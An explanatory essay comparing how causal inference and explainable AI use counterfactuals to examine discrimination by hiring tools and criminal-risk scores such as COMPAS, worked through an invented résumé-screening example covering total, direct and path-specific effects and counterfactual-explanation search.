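# Causal questions and counterfactual explanations in discrimination by hiring and criminal-risk algorithms

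## Two questions about one rejected applicant

Employers use software to sort job applications, and courts in the United States consult software that rates how likely a defendant is to offend again. Both kinds of software turn facts about a person into a number that someone then acts on. A person who gets an unfavorable score may suspect discrimination by race, sex or age. Researchers who investigate such suspicions often use counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. These researchers come from two fields. Causal inference (CI) is the study of how much difference one factor makes to a result, and explainable AI (XAI) is the study of why a computer model gave the output it did. Both fields use the word "counterfactual", but for different questions.

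*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) compares the two uses with examples from hiring and criminal justice. In hiring, the causal question is whether race affects the probability of an invitation to a job interview. The example from explainable AI is a message telling a rejected applicant that the prediction would have changed from rejected to invited if their résumé had included Python (a programming language) and AI. In criminal justice, where critics have disputed the fairness of risk scores such as COMPAS since 2016, the causal question is whether the algorithm is biased against African-Americans. The explanation for a defendant is that someone over 30 and Caucasian, but otherwise the same, would have been rated low-risk instead of high-risk.

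The first half of each pair concerns the *causal question* of whether, and by how much, a protected attribute affects the decision. Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race, sex or age, that the law forbids or limits as grounds for unequal treatment. The second half concerns the *explanation question* of which changes to this person's input data would have altered the tool's output. A *counterfactual explanation* is an answer to this second question in the form of a small change that gives a different output.

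The criminal-justice pair is less tidy than the other. "Biased" is broader than "affected by race", since people also call a tool biased when it makes more mistakes about one group than about another. The explanation itself also mentions race, so the two questions differ in what the person asking already has and is looking for, not in whether their subject is race or job skills.

Shmueli and colleagues write that neither causal inference nor explainable AI has a clear and comprehensive definition of "counterfactual", and that some writers simply give an example. In causal inference the word usually refers to an outcome that did not occur, and in explainable AI to inputs that the person did not have. Their own definition covers both uses by treating a counterfactual as an IF-THEN statement. The IF part describes a treatment group or a set of input values, and is untrue or unrealised. The THEN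 part describes the potential outcome, which is the outcome a unit (here, a person) would have under a given treatment, whether or not the unit received it. Statisticians use "treatment" for any factor whose effect they study, medical or not.

A researcher in causal inference fixes the IF part and estimates the THEN part, for example by asking what this applicant's chance of an interview would have been if the applicant had belonged to another race. A researcher in explainable AI starts with the THEN part, an invitation, and searches for what would have had to be different for the applicant to receive it. The definition stretches the term "potential outcome" a little, because in causal inference nobody can observe a potential outcome that did not occur. The THEN part of an explanation is only a model's output, which anyone with access to the model can obtain by running it again.

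### From inputs to outcomes

The *inputs* are the facts about a person that go into the tool, such as years of experience or the number of earlier arrests. The tool computes a *score* from the inputs, and a *cutoff* divides the scores into classes, such as suitable and unsuitable or low-risk and high-risk. The class is the tool's *prediction* about the person. The *decision* is what the employer or the judge does. The *real-world outcome* is what happens after the decision, for example whether the new employee does the job well or whether the released defendant commits another offence.

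A tool's prediction can differ from the decision that follows. A judge may release a defendant despite a high-risk rating. The outcome may also remain unknown, since an employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. In their hiring example, Shmueli and colleagues change the applicant's "prediction" from rejected to invited, which treats the prediction and the decision as the same thing. This is harmless if the employer always follows the tool, but if a person makes the final decision, changing the prediction may not change the decision.

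A score and a decision also need different explanations. Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) show this in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* with an earlier version of the Python example. They place the sentence about Python next to a ranking of the applicant's features by their contribution to the score, computed with a popular method called SHAP. Python ranks below several other features, yet adding it reverses the decision, while changing the higher-ranked features may not. An applicant who saw only the ranking might work on the wrong features.

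A *proxy* is an input that carries information about the protected attribute but is not the attribute itself. Postcodes are the standard example. People of different races often live in different neighbourhoods, so a tool with no input for race can still receive information about it through postcodes.

### How two fields came to share a word

The idea is older than either field. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (2024) traces it to the philosopher David Hume, who described a cause by saying that "if the first object had not been, the second never would have existed". Modern philosophical treatments usually start with David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973). It opens with the example, quoted in Arregui's *Counterfactuals* (2025), that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. Lewis reads this sentence as a claim about possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might have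 been. The sentence is true if kangaroos topple over in the worlds where they lack tails and which otherwise resemble ours as closely as that permits.

Shmueli and colleagues credit Lewis with the first formal account, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), Todd stated the idea in 1964 and Robert Stalnaker published a version of it in 1968. The encyclopedia also notes that a counterfactual in the philosophers' sense need not have a false IF part. Someone can say that if there had been intensive farming in the Americas before Columbus, the land would show certain marks, and then add that the land shows exactly those marks, as evidence that the farming took place. Shmueli and colleagues exclude such cases by definition. This exclusion makes no difference for a rejected applicant, because the applicant's IF part (other skills, another race) is always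 unrealised.

Statisticians developed their counterfactuals separately. Jerzy Neyman formalised potential outcomes in 1923, as *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* records. Few people noticed his work before the 1970s, and the usual reference is Donald Rubin's 1974 paper, *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*. Rubin defined a causal effect as the difference between what would happen to a unit under one treatment and under another, over the same time. One of his examples is a headache. Suppose that an hour ago I could have taken either two aspirins or just a glass of water. The effect of the aspirins is the difference between how my head would feel now in each case. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, later derived counterfactuals from a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of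 other variables and unobserved background factors.

The idea entered explainable AI through advertising. Companies do not want their advertisements next to pornography or hate speech, so software classifies web pages before an advertisement goes up, and the owner of a blocked page may want to know why. In 2014 Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, proposed to answer with a minimal set of words, meaning that the page changes class if all of them are removed but not if only some are. They had circulated the proposal three years earlier in a working paper, *Explaining Documents' Classifications*. For one page in the "adult" class, the set had six words, including "welcome". That word is plausible there because adult sites tend to greet visitors with a notice about their age.

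Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, extended the method from words to the kind of data a bank holds. In their example, a person with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000. They wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one, without anyone having to reveal how the model works inside. They borrowed the notion of the closest possible world from the philosopher David Lewis.

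Wachter and colleagues reversed the method they borrowed from Lewis. Lewis starts from an IF part, goes to the nearest worlds where it holds, and checks whether the THEN part also holds there. Wachter and colleagues start from the decision the person wanted and look for the nearest world that produces it. Kusner and colleagues had proposed *counterfactual fairness* in the same year, 2017. It requires that a person's prediction stay the same had their protected attribute, and everything it influences, been different. Wachter and colleagues contrast the two questions in a couple of sentences, noting that Kusner's group varies race or sex and requires the decision to stay the same, whereas Wachter's group considers only counterfactuals in which the decision changes.

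### The applicant and the tool

A reader can work out both answers by hand in a small invented case. An employer screens applicants with a tool that adds 2 points for Python, 2 points for a school on a preferred list and 1 point for each year of experience. The employer invites everyone who scores 5 or more, so the tool's prediction and the employer's decision are always the same.

The applicants belong to two groups, group 0 and group 1, which differ in a protected attribute such as race. Group membership is not an input. Everyone in group 0 attended a listed school, and half of group 1 did. The groups are otherwise alike. In each group, half the applicants know Python, and half have one year of experience while the other half have three. Python knowledge, experience and schooling vary independently within each group.

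The listed school is a proxy for group membership. An applicant without a listed school must belong to group 1, but having a listed school is weaker evidence of belonging to group 0. If the two groups are the same size, two out of three applicants with a listed school come from group 0.

Now take an applicant from group 1 who has no listed school, no Python and three years of experience.

| Input | Points | The applicant | The same applicant with Python |
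|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 2 if yes | 0 | 2 |
| Listed school | 2 if yes | 0 | 0 |
| Experience | 1 per year | 3 | 3 |
| Score | 5 needed | 3 | 5 |

The applicant scores 3 and gets no invitation. With Python, the score would have been 5, and the employer would have sent one. This counterfactual explanation is correct, but it mentions neither the applicant's group nor the applicant's school. It leaves open the causal question of whether group membership affected the decision. Anyone who takes up that question has to say whether they are measuring the *total effect* of group membership, which includes its effect through schooling, or its *direct effect*, with the other inputs held fixed.

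### Seven points of comparison

Shmueli and colleagues compare the two uses in a seven-row table, starting with purpose. Causal inference estimates an effect, often for someone choosing a policy. A regulator, for example, might want to know how much belonging to group 1 lowers an applicant's chance of an interview with this employer. A counterfactual explanation accounts for a single prediction. Data scientists use such explanations to find faults in their models, but Shmueli and colleagues think they are most valuable to the person a model has rejected.

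In causal inference, the quantity of interest is a difference between outcomes. Ideally, it is the outcome that occurred for each person minus the outcome that would have occurred under the other treatment. The regulator therefore receives a number, perhaps a gap in percentage points. In explainable AI, the quantity of interest is a set of altered input values, so the applicant receives the altered value "Python: yes".

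In the row for what the researcher modifies, the table lists "model" for causal inference and "data" for explainable AI. The entry is easy to misread because "model" means something different in each field. In explainable AI, the model is the screening tool, which stays fixed while the researcher tries different inputs. In causal inference, it is the analyst's account of how the world produces the data, including how people in each group come to attend their schools. To ask what would have happened if the applicant had been in group 0, the analyst changes the group variable in that account and traces the consequences.

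The assumptions are much heavier on the causal side. Shmueli and colleagues list four for the potential-outcomes approach:

- Consistency: each treatment comes in one version only.
- No interference: one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome.
- Unconfoundedness: among people with the same background characteristics, who receives the treatment has nothing to do with their potential outcomes.
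- Positivity: at every combination of those characteristics, treatment and non-treatment are both possible.

Even the invented case does not fully meet the last of these requirements. An analyst comparing the two groups among applicants without a listed school would find nobody from group 0, and collecting more applications of the same kind would not help. A counterfactual explanation requires an existing model that always returns the same output for the same input, but it does not require a comparison group. Some methods for finding explanations also require the model's training data or details of its internal mathematics.

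Researchers also evaluate the two kinds of result by different standards. They report an estimated effect with a standard error and a confidence interval, and run robustness checks to see whether it holds under other reasonable methods. They judge an explanation by whether the change it suggests is feasible, stays close to the person's actual data, alters few inputs, and still works after the model changes. The advice to learn Python alters only one input, but it can easily stop working when the model changes. If the employer raises the cutoff to 6 while the applicant is taking a course, 5 points will no longer bring an invitation.

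The two remaining rows are open to dispute. One is the level of aggregation, where Shmueli and colleagues put "sample" for causal inference and "unit" for explainable AI. Their reason is what the statistician Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference: nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment. Researchers therefore fall back on averages such as the average treatment effect,

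E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where Y(1) is a person's outcome with the treatment, Y(0) is the same person's outcome without it, and E stands for the average over everyone. But the averaging is a way round an obstacle. The effect itself, in Neyman's model and in Rubin's, belongs to a single unit. Where the thing under study is a piece of software, the obstacle is also smaller than usual, since an auditor can run one application twice, with one input altered, and read off both scores. Shmueli and colleagues allow for some movement here. They describe aggregation as a continuum, on which analysts can pool the explanations of many people or bring estimates of effects closer to the individual.

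The other disputed row gives the type of relationship as "causal" in one field and "correlation" in the other. This is based on a sound point, that a model learns from patterns in past data and those patterns need not reflect causes in the world. Perhaps earlier employees who knew Python did well because they had also had better training in general, in which case learning Python would not make anyone a better employee. Martens and Provost had already made the same distinction between explanations of how the world works and explanations of how the model works. But "correlation" is the wrong word for how the model's inputs relate to its predictions, and Shmueli and colleagues themselves write in the same discussion that an explanation describes what *causes* the model to give a certain prediction. Entering "yes" for Python raises the applicant's score from 3 to 5, whether or not Python has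 anything to do with good work.

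## What it means for race or sex to affect a decision

The rejected applicant from group 1 knows that Python skills would have changed the result, but this doesn't show whether group membership contributed to the rejection. Answering that question requires a definition of "affect" that can be used in calculations.

Potential outcomes provide the usual definition. Let Y(0) be the decision an applicant would receive as a member of group 0, and Y(1) the decision the same applicant would receive as a member of group 1, counting an invitation as 1 and a rejection as 0. Group membership affects the decision about this applicant if the two differ, and the effect is Y(1) − Y(0). The fundamental problem of causal inference, which Holland named in 1986, leaves one of the two values missing for every applicant, so researchers estimate the average effect:

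E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

The right-hand side is the useful one because it doesn't require both outcomes for the same person. An analyst can estimate E[Y(1)] from members of group 1 and E[Y(0)] from members of group 0, provided that each group is representative of the whole population.

In the invented case, four kinds of applicant are equally common in each group. The school makes the following difference to them.

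| Python | Experience | Score with a listed school | Score without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 years | 7, invited | 5, invited |
| Yes | 1 year | 5, invited | 3, rejected |
| No | 3 years | 5, invited | 3, rejected |
| No | 1 year | 3, rejected | 1, rejected |

The employer invites three of the four kinds of applicant if they have a listed school, but only one kind if they don't. Everyone in group 0 has a listed school, so the employer invites 75% of them. Only half of group 1 has one, so half of its applicants have a 75% chance of an invitation and the other half have a 25% chance, or 50% overall. The gap between the groups is 25 percentage points, which is also the average effect of group membership on invitations if membership causes the difference in schooling.

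### What the four assumptions demand of race

Under the potential-outcomes approach, a gap in outcomes between groups can be treated as a causal effect if four assumptions hold. These assumptions are easier to meet when the treatment is a pill than when it is race.

Consistency requires a single version of the treatment. A pill of a given dose nearly meets this requirement, but race includes ancestry, skin colour, name, upbringing and the reactions of strangers, and an employer may respond to only some of these. The analyst has to specify which of them the comparison changes. This problem is separate from the dispute over whether anyone can vary race at all.

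The hypothetical tool meets the condition of no interference when it scores applicants, because it compares each applicant's score with a fixed cutoff. The condition would fail if an employer invited only the ten highest scorers, since a higher score for one applicant could push another off the list. It would fail earlier, at school admission, if the listed schools had limited places and admitting one child meant turning another away.

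Unconfoundedness requires the analyst to account for every common cause of group membership and the decision. A drug trial rules out such causes by assigning the drug at random. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2017), Nabi and Shpitser treat sex as randomised by nature at conception. Race is harder, because children inherit it together with a neighbourhood and a family income. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim draw birthplace as a cause of race in their causal diagram, and mention historical segregation as a possible reason. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues expect demographic attributes to be free of confounding, but advise that an analyst who includes the mother's race as a cause of the child's should treat the mother's race as a protected attribute too.

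If the analyst misses a common cause, the gap between groups will differ from the effect. *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026) gives an example from schools. Suppose rates of ADHD diagnosis vary with a family's social and economic position, and this position also affects results in science and mathematics. Pupils with and without a diagnosis would then get different results even if the diagnosis affected no one's results. Researchers call this part of the gap *spurious*, and the whole gap is the total effect plus the spurious part.

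It is just as easy to make the mistake of adjusting for too much. In both groups, the employer invites 75% of applicants with a listed school. An analyst who compared only people with the same schooling would find no gap, because that comparison removes the route by which group membership affects invitations. To estimate the total effect of race, an analyst can adjust only for things that race does not influence, and few facts on a résumé meet that condition.

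Positivity, also called overlap, fails when almost everyone in a school or district belongs to one group, as with group 0 at the listed schools. The total effect can still be estimated in the invented case, because that does not involve adjusting for schools.

### One applicant in three steps

An average does not tell the rejected applicant much about the applicant's own case. For that, an analyst needs a structural causal model. In the version that Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) use in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, the equations come with a probability distribution over the background factors. For the invented case, two of the equations matter:

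School = 1 if Group = 0 or U = 1, and otherwise 0

Score = 2 × Python + 2 × School + Experience

Here U is a background factor that equals 1 for the half of all people who would attend a listed school whichever group they belonged to. Python and experience depend only on their own background factors.

Judea Pearl's procedure for an individual counterfactual has three steps: inferring the person's background factors from the record, changing the attribute, and recomputing everything that depends on it. The applicant belongs to group 1 and has no listed school, so U must be 0. If the group is changed to 0, the first equation gives the applicant a listed school, and the second gives a score of 0 + 2 + 3 = 5, which brings an invitation. Changing the group without updating the school would have kept the score at 3.

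Sometimes the answer is only a probability. Suppose a person in group 0 has three years of experience and no Python, scores 5 and gets an invitation. Everyone in group 0 has a listed school, so we can't infer this person's U from the record. If the same person had been in group 1, they would have had a one-half probability of keeping both the school and the invitation, and a one-half probability of losing both.

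### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect uses the applicant's score of 5, where the school changes with the group, and the direct effect uses the score of 3, where the school is held fixed. The *indirect effect* is the attribute's effect through other variables, called *mediators*. To separate the direct and indirect effects, researchers use Y(1, S(0)), the decision about a person in group 1 who has the school he or she would have had in group 0. Nabi and Shpitser compare such combinations to a nicotine patch, which delivers a smoker's nicotine without the smoke.

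| Effect | Formula | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] | 50% − 75% = −25 points |
| Direct | E[Y(1, S(0))] − E[Y(0)] | 75% − 75% = 0 |
| Indirect | E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, S(0))] | 50% − 75% = −25 points |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The direct effect is zero here because the tool has no input for group membership. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) notes that, in general, an attribute has no direct effect on a prediction that does not use it. But deleting the attribute does not remove the indirect effect of 25 points through the school.

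A "direct" effect is any effect that does not pass through the mediators the analyst has listed. An analyst who had no record of the applicants' schools would count all 25 points as direct, even though the formula does not include the applicant's group. This matters for *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026), a study of language models as résumé screeners. The study used US population statistics to generate 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations and had models score each one from 0 to 100. It split the effect of sex or race into a direct effect, an effect through education and experience, and an effect through name and address. Its 120 test cases combined different models, occupations, résumé formats and attributes.

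In six cases the direct and indirect effects cancelled out, so an auditor who measured only the total would have found no effect. In 53 cases, part of the effect came through qualifications and part through proxies. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, but any screener could produce such a pattern.

Yu and colleagues' result on direct effects is harder to interpret. They found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases without a photograph, even though these résumés did not state the applicant's sex or race, and they conclude that models infer the attribute and then use it. That may be so, but a model that infers sex from a first name is responding to the name, which is on the list of mediators. If the analysis held everything on the résumé fixed, the model would have nothing left to respond to. Before estimating effects, Yu and colleagues merged values of the variables that had very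 many. If first names were among these variables, some of the "direct" effect may be an effect of names that the merged categories were too coarse to capture.

### Counterfactual fairness

An auditor can turn these effects into requirements. Kusner and colleagues call a prediction Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for a person with attribute A = a and other data X = x,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

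for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. The notation A←a′ means that one sets the attribute to a′ and recomputes whatever depends on it, as in Pearl's third step. Both sides start from the same person's actual record, which makes this a requirement about individuals.

The invented tool fails the requirement because its prediction for the applicant changes from rejected to invited. Paraphrases of the requirement can make this failure easy to miss. Rho and colleagues, for example, introduce the idea as a change of race with all other attributes unchanged, which would keep the applicant at 3 points and let the tool pass.

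Kusner and colleagues also prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses no *descendants* of the attribute, which are the variables that the attribute influences directly or through other variables. In the invented case, the non-descendants are Python and experience. An employer who ignored schools and lowered the cutoff to 3 would invite 75% of each group, including the applicant.

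The condition is not necessary, as an example with red cars shows. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers like red cars, but so do members of a certain race, who are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. Setting prices by colour alone would be unfair because it would overcharge that race. A linear model that uses both colour and race avoids this by subtracting the part of the preference for red that is unrelated to aggression.

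Few variables in real records are causally unaffected by race or sex. Using only such variables is sufficient for counterfactual fairness, but Kusner and colleagues had none when they tried to predict first-year grades from data on 21,790 American law students. They believed that race and sex affected both available predictors, the entrance test and earlier grades. Instead, they assumed a hidden variable, "knowledge", inferred it from the scores, and predicted from that. The typical error rose to 0.929, from 0.873 with all inputs. Deleting only race and sex gave an error of 0.894, but those predictions were not counterfactually fair. Adding stronger, unchecked assumptions about how race and sex affect the scores reduced the fair version's error to 0.918.

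Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, propose a check that needs no hidden variables. It runs the classifier on only the inputs that the attribute does not affect and compares the output with the original. The result can depend on how the classifier handles the missing inputs. If the invented tool gave 0 points for a missing school, the applicant would score 3 both times, and the check would detect no problem.

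### Paths that may be acceptable

Counterfactual fairness rules out every causal path from the attribute to the decision. Many people would accept some paths, and their standard example is graduate admission at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted men at a higher rate than women, a difference that Plečko and Bareinboim put at 14%. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and once statisticians adjusted for department, women did slightly better than men. If a university may let applicants choose a department and may admit by department, sex affected admission along an acceptable path.

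In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) build this judgment into a definition. A *resolving variable* is one that the attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory, such as a justified requirement in hiring. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some causal path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. They call this the sceptic's viewpoint, because every path counts as discriminatory unless someone has justified it. From their benevolent viewpoint, a path is discriminatory only if it passes through a variable that someone has labelled an objectionable proxy. If nobody has labelled the school list as either kind of variable, the invented tool discriminates from the sceptic's viewpoint but not from the benevolent one.

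Nabi and Shpitser separate acceptable from discriminatory causal paths between race or sex and a decision, and call the choice of discriminatory paths a "domain specific issue". In their example, a construction firm tests applicants for strength and knows how many children they have. Sex influences both. They consider the path through the strength test acceptable for construction work (though not for accounting), and the path through the number of children unacceptable. They consider a model fair when the effect along the unacceptable paths is zero or close to it.

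*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) applies the same idea to the individual. A decision is fair if it would have been the same had the attribute been different along the unfair paths only. The method corrects the variables on those paths instead of discarding them. If the path through the school is unfair, it replaces the applicant's school with the one they would have had in group 0. The score becomes 5, and the invitation rate in group 1 rises to 75%. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out that path-specific fairness becomes counterfactual fairness when every path counts as unfair.

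The invented tool gets the following verdicts.

| Requirement | If the school list is justified | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| No direct effect | Met | Met |
| Counterfactual fairness | Not met | Not met |
| No effect along unacceptable paths | Met | Not met |

The last row depends entirely on the school list. Records of earlier employees might show whether graduates of listed schools do better work. *Mind the Gap* (2024) uses this kind of fact to limit effects even along acceptable paths, so that the attribute affects the score only as much as it affects the real-world outcome. On that view, two points for a school that makes no difference to the work would be too many. But if the graduates do slightly better work, more records will not settle whether that advantage justifies two points that half of group 1 cannot earn, when the employer could give everyone a test instead. That depends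 on what employers owe to applicants.

### Doubts about the graph

All these verdicts presuppose a causal graph, a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects. Plečko and Bareinboim stress that statistical measures alone cannot distinguish one causal mechanism from another, even with unlimited data. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on the observed data can in general determine whether the best possible predictor shows unresolved discrimination, even when everyone agrees which variables are resolving, because two different graphs can generate exactly the same data. Their proof relies on influences that happen to cancel out, but they argue that such cancellation is not unusual in this field, since designers of fair predictors aim for it.

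Claims about individuals are harder to test. Kusner and colleagues concede that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable. Suppose we change the invented case so that half of *each* group attended a listed school. Group membership might make no difference to anyone's schooling, or it might reverse everyone's, so that each person who attended a listed school would have missed it in the other group, and vice versa. Both possibilities fit the records equally well, and both would fit the results of an experiment that assigned people to groups at random. The average effect is zero in both cases. Kusner and colleagues want a requirement about individuals because an average of zero can conceal harm to half of the people and favours to the other half, but nobody can fully test such a requirement.

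Causal graphs of the same data also differ in practice. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three standard algorithms for learning causal graphs on the Adult dataset, a widely used set of American income records. One algorithm drew an arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths. Another kept a direct path from sex but found none from race. The third left most of the arrows undecided and confirmed only a path from marital status. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) analysed the same dataset with a graph chosen beforehand, and attributed about 16 points of a 19-point income gap between women and men to a direct effect of sex. That figure depends on the graph being correct, and the most cautious of the three algorithms would not have supported it.

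Two analyses of COMPAS, both using Florida records that the news organisation ProPublica published, disagree more sharply. Nabi and Shpitser assumed that race can influence the score both directly and through prior convictions, and accepted the path through convictions as fair. They had no access to the real model, so they fitted an approximation, in which being African-American instead of Caucasian multiplied the odds of a high score by 2.1 along the direct path. Rho and colleagues combined a graph-learning algorithm with background knowledge and produced a graph with no path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects were therefore zero before they had estimated anything, and they reported that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race. They attributed a difference of 23 to 28 percentage points in the chance of a high score to hidden common causes, and argued that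 this spurious difference is still unfair.

Some defenders of causal analysis reply with methods that require the user to specify less of the causal graph. Plečko and Bareinboim's *standard fairness model* sorts the variables into the attribute, the outcome, possible common causes of the two, and mediators between them. The analyst need not draw the arrows within each set. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same scheme for language models. The sorting is still an assumption, and it can change the result. Moving prior convictions from the mediators to the common causes, for example, reclassifies an indirect effect as a spurious one. *FairPFN* (2025) presents a model that removes unfair effects without requiring a graph from the user. Given the result of Kilbertus and colleagues, such a model cannot infer the right graph from the data alone, so its developers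 must have supplied the missing assumptions in some other form.

Another reply is sensitivity analysis, which measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn the finding. In the invented case, the groups differ by 50 points in attendance at listed schools, and each point of that difference changes the invitation rate by half a point. A hidden factor, such as the region where a family lives, might influence both group membership and schooling. If it accounts for 20 of the 50 points, the total effect shrinks from 25 points to 15. The effect would fall to zero only if the factor accounted for all 50. A regulator can consider whether that is believable without knowing what the factor is.

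When the data and the graph are not enough to determine a single number for an effect, researchers can report a range, as Rho and colleagues do for COMPAS. They estimate that being over 30 directly lowers the chance of a high score by 0 to 24 percentage points. The indirect effect of being male is between −6 and +17 points, so even its direction is uncertain. These ranges allow for hidden causes within the chosen graph but not for mistakes in the graph itself, so the estimate of zero for race has no range. Kusner and colleagues mention a remedy for such mistakes, which is to require approximate fairness under several rival models at once. When an effect cannot be calculated, some researchers delete arrows from the graph until it can be. Nabi and Shpitser warn against this, calling it "redefining success".

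Zanna and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will remain and want analysts to state it openly. They propose that a "Causal Card" accompany any causal claim about fairness. The card includes the graph, the assumptions, the known omissions, whether the finding is stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved, and what the institution did in response. For the Adult data, the finding on the card would be that one algorithm found no path from race to salary in the recorded variables. This would not establish that race has no influence on salary, because the data don't include inherited wealth or discrimination by employers.

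## How a counterfactual explanation is found and what it claims

A computer finds a counterfactual explanation by altering one person's record until the tool gives the output the person wanted, and then reports what it altered.

Wachter and colleagues wrote this search as an optimisation problem. They look for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

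Here x is the person's actual input, f is the model and y′ is the desired output. The first term is the squared difference between the model's output for the altered input x′ and the desired output. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the altered input and the actual one. The number λ sets how much missing the desired output counts relative to distance. Developers train many models in much the same way, but they adjust the model instead of the input, so the same software can train models and find counterfactuals.

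For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k,

which adds up the changes to all inputs k. MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of input k. To calculate it, one takes the median of the input, measures how far each person is from it, and takes the median of those distances. Dividing by this number makes a change cheap if people differ widely on that input and expensive if most of them are alike. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squared ones, also favours solutions that leave most inputs as they were.

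The rejected applicant has three years of experience and scores 3, but needs 5. Half of all applicants have one year of experience and half have three, so the median is 2, everyone is 1 away from it, and the MAD is 1. Python, coded as 0 or 1, has a MAD of 0.5. Dividing each change by its MAD gives a distance of 1/0.5 = 2 for adding Python and 2/1 = 2 for adding two years of experience. The last three columns give the total that the search is meant to minimize.

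| Altered input | Score | Distance | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 |
| One more year | 4 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Two more years | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Python | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With λ at 0.2, the best solution is to change nothing. At 0.5, it is to add one year of experience, which would not bring an invitation. The best solution reaches 5 points only when λ exceeds 1. Wachter and colleagues therefore keep raising λ until the output is close enough to the target.

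The table leaves out the listed school because the formula doesn't work for it. If the two groups are the same size, three quarters of applicants attended a listed school, so the median is 1. Most applicants are at the median, which makes the MAD 0, and the formula then divides by zero. Whoever runs the search must choose another scale for schooling, and this choice determines whether the school counts as a smaller or larger change than Python.

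The choice of distance matters just as much with real data. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance test, then searched for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the search tended to alter earlier grades, because they span a narrow range and even large changes to them counted as small distances. It produced a grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another, on a scale that normally ends near 4. It also gave race meaningless values such as 0.9, until the researchers forced it to be 0 or 1. Scaling each input by its spread brought the grades back into a normal range. With the MAD formula, the grades did not change, and a typical result was that a student with a test score of 39 would have had an average prediction with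 a score of 34.

### Which explanation the applicant hears

Besides a short distance (*proximity*) and few altered inputs (*sparsity*), researchers usually ask for *validity* (the altered input gives the desired output), *plausibility* (the altered record looks like a real one) and *actionability* (the person could make the change). *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a similar list and adds *causality* (the change is consistent with causal relations between inputs).

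| Requirement | Python | Listed school | Two more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proximity | 2 | Depends on the scale | 2 |
| Sparsity | One input | One input | One input |
| Plausibility | Yes | Yes | No |
| Actionability | Yes | No | Yes, by waiting |

The suggestion of one more year is invalid because it leaves the applicant at 4 points. The three remaining suggestions are equally sparse, but sparsity would matter for an applicant with one year of experience and neither Python nor a listed school. This person scores 1 and could reach 5 with four more years, or with Python and two more years. Both changes have a distance of 4, but the first is preferable on sparsity because it alters only one input.

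Plausibility favours the other answer, since no applicant in the data has five years of experience. Requiring plausibility helps to rule out unrealistic results. Wachter and colleagues point out that their search is mathematically almost the same as the one that produces *adversarial perturbations*, tiny changes to an image that people can barely see but that make a classifier label it differently. The changed image is close to the original, but a camera would not produce it. However, resemblance to past data is a poor test of what a person can do. An applicant can stay in work until they have five years of experience, even if nobody with five years has applied so far. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore distinguish plausible changes, which are believable, from feasible ones, which a person can carry out.

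If the employer applies all five requirements, only the explanation about Python remains. Without the actionability requirement, the one about the listed school would remain too. Both explanations are true, both change one input, and real applicants match both altered records. An applicant who wants advice can't use the one about school, because nobody can go back and attend a different school. But it explains why the tool rejected this person exactly as well as the one about Python does, and the actionability requirement excludes it only because the applicant can't act on it.

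An actionability rule can also exclude every explanation. An applicant with Python, one year of experience and no listed school scores 3, and could reach 5 with a listed school or two more years of experience. If the employer regards both changes as outside the applicant's control, no explanation remains.

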